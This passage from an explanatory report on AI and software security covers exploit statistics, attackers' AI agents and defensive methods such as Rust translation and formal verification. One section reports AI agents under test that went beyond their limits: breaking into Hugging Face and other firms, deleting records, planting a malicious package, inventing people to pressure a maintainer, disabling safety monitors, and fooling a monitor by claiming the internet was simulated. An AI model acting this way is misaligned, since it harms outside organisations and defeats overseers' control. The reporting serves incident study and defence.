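But the share can fall without any change in attacks. If companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If companies then disclose 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls by 60%, to 0.56%. The table repeats this calculation for three estimates of how much disclosures rose, starting from the more exact figure of 1.42%.

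| Rise in disclosures | Share exploited if attacks stay constant | Fall in share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 times (all flaws, average firm) | 0.65% | 55% |
| 2.5 times (high-impact flaws only) | 0.57% | 60% |
| 3.1 times (all flaws, more weight on large firms) | 0.46% | 68% |
| Share after the measured fall | 0.50% | 65% |

The estimate of 3.1 times is probably the most relevant here, because the exploited share pools every flaw and so depends heavily on Microsoft and Google, whose disclosures rose most. Extra disclosures could therefore explain the whole fall. Mosk agrees in the body of his paper, where he writes that the lower probability "reflects dilution".

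Microsoft's monthly updates show the same effect. According to figures from the security company Brinqa, Microsoft fixed 487 flaws in the first three updates after Glasswing began, and attackers were already exploiting three of them. In the next three updates it fixed 1,936, and attackers were already exploiting five. The share of fixed flaws that were already being exploited fell by 58%, although the number rose.

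The number of exploited flaws is therefore the better measure. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk's best estimate is that this number fell by about a third relative to the 26 other large firms. But his margin of error runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%, so he treats the number as unchanged. He says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. That is true for flaws exploited within three months, but for flaws exploited within one month, his margin of error includes a rise to about 2.6 times the earlier number.

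The fall in the share is uncertain too. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the other large firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears a median of 175 days after publication, so the main comparison relies on only eight exploited flaws in Chinese products in the three-month window. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

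### Did early access prevent zero-days?

The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication, known as zero-days, fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms. This is weaker evidence that defenders were getting to flaws first than it appears, because adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas scanning finds flaws without any attack having taken place.

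If defenders had fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should also have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk points out that a fall might come later, since attackers had probably prepared, before the launch, most of the zero-days they used between April and September. For now, his evidence is that attackers weren't known to be using most of the extra flaws. It doesn't establish that they would have used them if the companies hadn't fixed them. The claim in the paper's abstract that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them" is less careful, because it suggests that attackers were going to exploit them.

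A public scoring system that predicts the chance of exploitation rated the extra flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, although early scores partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers apparently had many more usable flaws but didn't use more of them, at least in the first three months.

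Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return. If so, publishing more flaws need not cause more attacks, but repairing some flaws need not reduce attacks either, because attackers can choose others. AI agents could raise that capacity. The attackers Mosk studied had no access to Mythos Preview, and his data end in October 2026, so the data mostly cover the defenders' head start.

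### Google's wider count

Attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws across the software industry. The counts below are from figures Google's threat researchers published on 30 September, as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Some monthly averages are rounded.

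| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaws in the period | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The number of exploited flaws rose by about 70% a month. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited, but the table shows that disclosures doubled between January and August, and a small share of a much larger number can still mean more attacks.

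The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. Without that month, the 2026 average is about nine a month, barely above the 2025 average of eight. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that a single campaign or a vendor's release schedule can easily distort monthly counts this small. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's totals at 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. With August included, the 2026 average of eleven a month would come to 132 over a full year, well above that range, so the figures for the rest of 2026 will be a useful check on the rise.

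N-days account for more of the growth than zero-days. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about three N-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of software and turn published fixes into exploits, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). This fits what Anthropic and Epoch AI found in their experiments, but attackers could also be exploiting more N-days because companies are publishing more fixes.

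Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI is not yet good enough to find many important ones, or that attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden. He thought the second less likely. The first is hard to accept as he put it, because in OpenAI's Linux run, reported a month later, a model found hundreds of serious flaws. A simpler explanation is that few attackers had a model that good in the summer of 2026, or that those who did had no need for it.

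Other evidence suggests that exploitation has been steadier. Brinqa cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier periods. Google's count is lower, includes July and August, and has no 31-day limit, so both counts could be right. But the claim that exploitation rose by 70% in 2026 relies on one company's observations.

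### Flaws that AI found and attackers used

VulnCheck also checked the 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic against its own list of exploited flaws and found that attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%). Garrity cites this as a reason to doubt that the flaws Anthropic found are as dangerous as the company implied when it launched Glasswing.

Two cases are too few to conclude much from. In Mosk's data, which draw partly on the same list, attackers exploited about 0.9% of all flaws within two months of publication. At that rate, they would have exploited about four of Anthropic's 442 flaws, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Some of the 442 have also been public for less than two months. Both sides would expect a low number anyway, since attackers may ignore a flaw because it is useless to them or because users have already installed the fix.

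Attackers have exploited some AI-found flaws. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Within four days of publication one group of attackers was using it, and five more followed within a week, Help Net Security reports. They stole data and installed malicious software. The PHP flaws are a later example. In both cases the software was reachable from the internet, and attackers could exploit it before every owner had installed the fix. Google describes such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

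Flaws that AI finds may be more likely to be worth attacking than other flaws. Half of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-found let an attacker run commands on another machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at important software. Google also misses many AI-found flaws, because catalogue entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without publishing anything.

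### Attackers with AI of their own

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google doesn't think the attacker, a criminal group, used Google's own model, Gemini. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that finding it early "may have prevented that from happening". The Next Web reports, without the "may", that Google prevented the attack. It adds that the flaw was in the program's login rules, which enforced a check but also contained a built-in exception to it. A model that interprets what code means might notice such a contradiction, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss.

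The same report found strong interest in AI-assisted flaw discovery among groups linked to China and North Korea, according to Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*. That interest doesn't show that the groups have succeeded. Google counted 141 exploited flaws up to August, but identified only one exploit that it believes AI helped to build. AI could have helped to build others too, because an exploit seldom shows how it was made.

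By November Google had found a more independent system. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes an exposed server running a set of AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared software from before and after security updates to work out what each update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. Other scripts on the server were for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access. Google called this the first observed attack in which AI discovered and exploited flaws by itself.

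The system "discovered" flaws only in a limited sense, because it started from published updates and was therefore looking for N-days. It did the same job as the models in the Firefox and Windows experiments, but a real attacker was using it. Google judged from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, which is less informative than a list of confirmed break-ins would be. The models ran on the attacker's own equipment, so no AI company could refuse the requests or close the account.

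Attackers have also adopted agent systems that anyone can download. Rediff reports that Google saw one, CAIRN, used in intrusions at organisations including American aerospace firms. Another group adapted PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October. Google says such systems find relatively simple flaws, which would be enough against a company months behind on its updates.

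### The British assessment

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on 3 November. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, and 80 of the incidents were nationally significant. It gave support in 337 cases. These totals cover only one year, so they don't show whether attacks are increasing.

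The review found that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or deceiving people, and that even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which the victim had not installed an available patch. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) notes that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new kind of attack. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents in large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service. Using AI to repair source code would not stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords.

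The NCSC's warnings are mostly about the future. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. His reason was that attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale. The NCSC also thinks attackers will probably use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. These are informed forecasts from an agency that sees intelligence others don't, but it also has an interest in persuading organisations to spend more on security.

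### How both pictures can be true

The companies with early access may be defending themselves as well as before while attackers do more damage elsewhere. Mosk studied 13 organisations that can afford large security teams, while Google and the NCSC look at everyone. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-assisted defence, and expects those with old technology and little money to fall behind and become more attractive targets. Murphy and Stone predicted much the same for trailing-edge companies.

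The studies also count different things. Mosk counts flaws, not victims. If attackers use one flaw against ten companies one year and a similar flaw against 10,000 the next, he counts one flaw in each year. PHP2Shell appears in the catalogue as two flaws, however many servers attackers eventually take over.

His three-month limit also leaves out later attacks. Suppose Microsoft publishes a fix in April, a hospital never installs it, and a criminal first exploits the flaw in November. The attack came through a Glasswing firm's product, but the flaw doesn't count as exploited within three months. The NCSC describes this kind of attack as common, and it becomes more likely as companies publish more fixes that some of their customers don't install. Mosk notes that updated data would allow longer periods. Longer periods would help, but the data still wouldn't show how many victims there were.

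The difference could also be temporary. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects that developers will eventually build AI checks into their work and make code harder to exploit than ever, but sees "a critical window of risk" before then. He runs Google's security products business, so he has a commercial interest in that warning. But his prediction matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. Nobody can yet tell from these counts which stage the industry has reached.

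### Attacks that never happened

When a company repairs a flaw and no attack follows, the public record doesn't show whether the repair protected anybody. Attackers might never have found the flaw, might have found it the following week, or might already have been using it without anyone noticing.

Counts of attacks miss those that go undetected, which is a serious gap. Charrier and colleagues warn that routers and other devices at the edge of a network often can't run the software that detects intruders, so Google probably undercounts zero-days in them. They also saw browser zero-days fall to a record low in 2025, but could not fully determine how much of the fall came from browsers becoming harder to attack and how much from attackers becoming better at hiding. Any future fall in attacks on the Glasswing firms will be hard to interpret for the same reason, particularly since those firms'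 own security teams do part of the detecting.

Even a real benefit would be hard to see so soon. At about four zero-days a month, the Glasswing firms would expect 24 in six months. If early access had prevented a quarter of them, there would have been 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A few more years of data would make such an effect visible, but by then attackers will have had comparable models for some time, and many more companies will have joined the access programmes.

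Old records could give an earlier answer, as Amazon's did for the PHP flaws. Once the details of a flaw found by Mythos Preview are public, companies that store network traffic could search it for signs of earlier attacks that used the flaw. A match would mean that an attacker already knew about the flaw and that the repair removed a way for them to attack. The search would miss attacks that left no trace, so it would give only a minimum count of the flaws attackers already knew about, but no such count exists today.

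## What harm has come from building and testing these models?

AI models broke into real organisations in 2026 without any attacker telling them to. In most known cases, the developer or an outside testing firm had set the model a hacking exercise to measure its skill, and the model went beyond the exercise. Building models that can hack has therefore caused harm even before an attacker gets hold of one.

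### What the models reached

The most serious case began with an OpenAI test of how well models can write exploits. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported in August that the agents ran code on 41 of the units that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of the company's machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and got access to some internal data and to credentials, the passwords and keys that open live systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

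The agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, used an account at another, unnamed service, and gained administrator control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

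OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of test, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and they shut the service down. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July. It concedes that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed them or failed to act.

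OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and a later search found a fourth. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

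| Anthropic model | What it reached | What it did there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A third party's systems | Read a user's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | A public software registry, then a security company | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a database |
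| Internal research model | A company's internet-facing application | Broke in, then stopped |

The deleted records appear in the assessment Anthropic published in September but not in its July account, which mentioned only credentials and several hundred rows of data. The two victims Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest break-in then known had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth break-in dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

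Meta and Google had similar cases, both in tests run by Irregular. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Irregular attributed this to the problem Anthropic had already described. Google confirmed on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May by guessing passwords or using publicly available ones. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists both cases. Neither company has published an account as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so the damage is harder to judge.

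AISI, the British institute, had its own incident in late July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

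AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant. In the worst case that person was a maintainer, and maintainers are already overstretched.

OpenAI's review of its agents' internet use continued to find further incidents. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed.

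The known damage from all these cases is small compared with that from a serious criminal attack. It consists of stolen credentials and data, some deleted records, and time lost by the victims. Much of the damage was limited because the models were searching for the answer to an exercise and had no use for anything else they found.

### What the developers paused and changed

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and locked its weights away. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training of other models for two weeks, and that Anthropic paused some of its own training for several weeks. In September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

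Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and restarted them under conditions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A monitor now blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, and must tell the model which systems it may attack. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

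OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. AISI now requires a reason for connecting any cyber test to the internet, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

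These measures look sensible, but most of them come from the organisations whose earlier precautions failed. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have examined the OpenAI case together, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate its four incidents.

When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught this behaviour.

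### Cyber skill, careless testing or agents in general?

If these break-ins came only from careless testing, better test environments would prevent them, and they would have little bearing on AI for defence. Anthropic first leaned towards this view, describing its incidents in July as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. The models also broke into most victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which don't require an exceptional model.

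By September Anthropic still thought that properly isolated tests would have prevented the break-ins, but it had concluded that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers restarted it from points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had also been reassured that the internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When researchers reran that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

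Careless set-up explains even less of the British case, because AISI connected the agents to the internet on purpose. A mistake in some runs made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed agents to look elsewhere. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

Some of the trouble comes from autonomous agents in general. OpenAI's first warnings in May came from agents that were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, not hacking. Anthropic later used simulations to test hacking and ordinary work separately. In the hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In the ordinary software or data work, the agent could finish only by getting past the limits of its environment.

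| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to get past the limits in ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Willingness to break the rules clearly doesn't rise steadily with capability. Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, tried hardest to get out of the test environment, while Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried. The exact percentages are less reliable, because an automated tester was actively provoking the models and any model that treated the environment as fake was correct.

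The incidents disclosed since October have mostly involved ordinary work too. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents switched off or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. Anthropic revealed that Claude Haiku 4.5, while practising tasks on random web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone else, but had never run them.

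Cyber skill matters mainly because it determines how much damage a badly behaved agent can do. An agent that ignores limits but can't hack will usually get stuck or send a foolish message. The agents that entered Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, and models are useful to defenders because they can find such flaws.

Testing for this skill also creates a danger. Testers instruct the model to attack something, reward persistence, and repeat the exercise thousands of times with the usual safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software used in its public products make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

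Haste in training may also contribute. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, its researchers deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 of them. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did. This was only a simulation, and Anthropic doesn't regard cheating as the sole cause, but the result shows one way hurried development can produce a more dangerous model. Anthropic cites the incidents as a reason to slow frontier AI development.

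These incidents count against some kinds of defensive work more than others. A company that uses an existing model to scan its own code on an isolated machine runs little risk of a similar break-in. A security team that lets a less restricted model attack live systems runs more, because the model has instructions to attack, weaker safeguards and a network connection. For this reason, Anthropic is writing rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The incidents count most against training new models with greater hacking skill, because each one must go through the kind of training and testing in which the break-ins happened.

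### Theft and copying

A developer can also lose control of a model if it is stolen. A thief who copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it on their own computers without safeguards or monitoring. Defenders would then lose almost all of their head start over that thief. Customers with early access normally use a model through the developer's service and never hold its weights, so giving more defenders access adds little to the risk of theft.

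Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft among the company's security goals. In early April Anthropic decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. None of the incidents above is known to have involved stolen weights. Still, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of the company's research systems, and an intruder with a similar model could attempt the same.

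A developer with only an account, or many accounts, can copy a strong model's abilities through distillation. The developer sends the model a large number of questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. The copy is usually imperfect, but distillation can save much of the cost of working out how to solve the tasks. A model on general sale is therefore more exposed to copying than one that only vetted customers can use.

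Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported the suggestion but gave no evidence for it, and Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Similar test results don't establish copying, because developers who use similar methods and data can produce similar models. Records showing that accounts had sent OpenAI or Anthropic huge numbers of requests suited to copying a model would be much better evidence.

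If the claim is true, it would help explain why open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. It would also mean that releasing a strong model sooner lets others start copying it sooner, making it harder for defenders to lengthen their lead by speeding up frontier AI development.

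## Can defence be advanced without advancing attack?

A developer that trains a model to hack has to guard it, test it and keep others from copying it. Many other ways of protecting software would be of little use to criminals. Funders could support those methods first. Philosophers set out the reasons for this long before AI could find software flaws.

### From Bostrom to "d/acc"

Nick Bostrom set out the principle of differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Bostrom expected people to develop most important technologies eventually, so he thought the order in which they arrive matters a good deal. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds the same aim much earlier among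 the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make conquest impractical.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. It cites climate policy as a precedent, since that policy has favoured low-emission technologies over the ones they replace. The technologies it favours include defences against a danger and low-risk substitutes for a dangerous technology. In software, a system that detects intruders is a defence, and a programming language that prevents common mistakes is a substitute for one that allows them.

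Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, which means building quickly but favouring technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. Cyber defence is one of his main examples. He also prefers protection that doesn't require an authority to decide who deserves it. A safer programming language fits that preference because it protects everyone who runs software written in it, whereas staged access requires someone to choose the defenders.

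The standard objection is that nobody can reliably predict which side a technology will help. When security teams first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Anthropic says that attackers did, but that fuzzers later became a critical part of defence. Someone applying Bostrom's principle in those early years might well have tried to hold fuzzers back.

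A protective technology may also depend on a dangerous one. AI can translate old code into a safer language cheaply only because models became good at programming, which also made them good at breaking into systems. Ten years ago this would have been a serious difficulty for a funder, but the models now exist, and a funder can pay for one use of them without paying for another. It is also easier to judge what an attacker would gain from a particular tool than to predict the effect of "AI for cyber defence" as a whole.

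### Rewriting old code in a safer language

C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. The PHP2Shell flaws were mistakes of this kind. About 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from memory mistakes, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Rust, a newer language, checks how a program uses memory before it runs, and a program that breaks the rules can't be built. IFP wants a non-profit to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million, or $1 a line.

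IFP expects this to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that every flaw costs $3,000 to fix. A flaw then costs $27,000 on average, so a saving of $2 billion implies about 74,000 memory flaws, or one per 1,350 lines. That is more than twice the density that OpenAI's October run found in the Linux code it covered, though the run counted only one kind of flaw. But if IFP's other figures are right, the project would cover its cost by removing only about 3,700 flaws, or one per 27,000 lines.

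The harder problem is checking the translations. IFP says that human review now takes longer than translation, and it would spend about 70% of the budget on expert staff. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, that $70 million pays for 280 years of work. Each person would have to review about 1,600 lines every working day and do nothing else. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a more extreme goal from the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt: "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". An engineer reading one line per second for eight hours a day would not finish a million lines in a month. Projects on this scale therefore depend on automated checks.

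The main way to check a translated program is to run it and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. DARPA funds research on such methods through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes an open source tool in which a language model translates the code and the surrounding software tests whether the two versions behave alike. Intel's developers put safety and correctness first and leave elegance for later. AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight, according to daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. A million-line program would have to be split into at least 200 pieces of that size, which would also have to work together.

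The best evidence for Rust comes from new code. kirancodes.me's *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* cites Google's report of a 1,000-fold reduction in memory vulnerabilities with Rust in Android, but expresses doubt that language models can rewrite old C code with similar results. A translation has to preserve behaviour that other programs rely on, even if nobody documented or tested it, and a mistake there can introduce a new flaw. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections, so a translation that relies heavily on this can keep mistakes from the original.

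An attacker would gain little from having a code translation tool but could learn from its output. If the original program and its translation respond differently to malformed input, the difference may reveal a memory flaw in the original, which many people will still be running. People who translate software should therefore treat such differences as vulnerability reports and get the original fixed before publishing the translation.

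Rewriting also doesn't fix other kinds of mistake. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which affected systems around the world, was in a library for Java, a language that already prevents most memory mistakes. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* says that Microsoft's plan won't help the old systems that run taxes, payments and social security. IFP itself expects attackers to shift to other methods, particularly deceiving people.

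### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification covers every possible input to a program, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineers describe mathematically what the program should do, then prove that the code does it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

This has been extremely labour-intensive. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that the proof for about 8,700 lines of C had taken roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 2.8 million lines that OpenAI's agents examined in Linux would take more than 6,000 person-years. AI could reduce the labour, and its unreliability matters less here than in most security work because the checking program rejects faulty proofs, so a weak model would only waste computing time. IFP also regards translation into Rust as a good first step, since Rust's checks establish some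 of what a proof would need.

But the checking program can't determine whether engineers have described the right behaviour. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to attack the exchange that sets up an encrypted Wi-Fi connection, even though researchers had already proved it secure. The proof was still correct, but it didn't cover the installation of keys, and the attack made a device install the same key twice. An AI model that writes both the description and the proof could make the same kind of error on a much larger scale, so people still need to read the description.

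Attackers who read a finished proof mostly learn where not to look. They may learn more from an unfinished one, because the step that the tool can't prove is sometimes a real flaw. Owners can limit this by keeping failed attempts private. Verification suits small components that many systems share, such as encryption code. The rest of a large program will probably have to rely on methods that take less effort.

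### Putting code out of reach

Developers can also protect a program by reducing the amount of code that strangers can make it run, which doesn't require finding its flaws or rewriting it. Mynavi News' *ClaudeがOpenSSHなど25のOSSを解析、493件のセキュリティ問題を発見* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a study on 20 October 2026 in which Claude looked for unnecessary exposure in 25 open source projects with more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 affected security, and reported 493 issues. Many of these issues would not let an attacker in on their own.

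Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports on Claude's analysis of 25 open-source projects. Eleven of the projects are meant to serve only users who have logged in, but all 11 contained code that people could reach before logging in, which the developers had not intended. Across the 25 projects, Claude also found 162 combinations of settings that affected security and that the software accepted without warning. In 94 of these combinations, one setting switched off a protection that another was supposed to provide.

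Four unrelated projects let administrators block computers by name, but their servers looked up the name of each connecting computer only if a separate setting was on. With that setting off, the server compared the blocked name with a numerical address, which never matched, so it let the computer in. In another project, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings made a server accept anyone, even though its administrator had told it to require a certificate.

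The study's main example was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Claude found that it contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new kind of digital signature. Anybody who connected could make the server run this code, even if the administrator had excluded that kind of signature, because the server read a visitor's key before checking whether it accepted that type.

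OpenSSH (2026) moved the check forward in its August release and credited the suggestion to Anthropic's Christopher Rohlf. Claude found that this repair was incomplete, because a visitor could misstate the type of key and certificates offered another route to some of the code. A release on 6 October, 56 days after the first, put the checks inside the code that reads the key. Together, the changes reduced the OpenSSH code that people could reach before logging in by about a fifth in a standard build. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes this more loosely as 20% of the code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026), the October release also enabled a signature type based on the same algorithm. Servers that accept it may therefore have to expose some of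 the blocked code again.

### Why this works against unknown flaws

If a stranger can reach *L* lines of a program, with an average of *d* flaws per line, the stranger can use at most *d* × *L* flaws. Repairs lower *d*, but somebody has to find each flaw first. Restricting access lowers *L* without anyone needing to know where the flaws are or whether there are any. By the old rule of thumb of one serious bug per 3,000 lines, OpenSSH's 4,500 experimental lines would contain one or two, and the new checks keep strangers from reaching them. TechRadar quotes Anthropic as saying that the method also covers flaws "that are already being quietly exploited".

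Removing a fifth of the reachable code could remove more than a fifth of the reachable flaws, because new experimental code probably has more flaws per line than code that experts have studied for decades. But anyone with an account, including a criminal who has stolen one, can still reach a flaw behind a login check.

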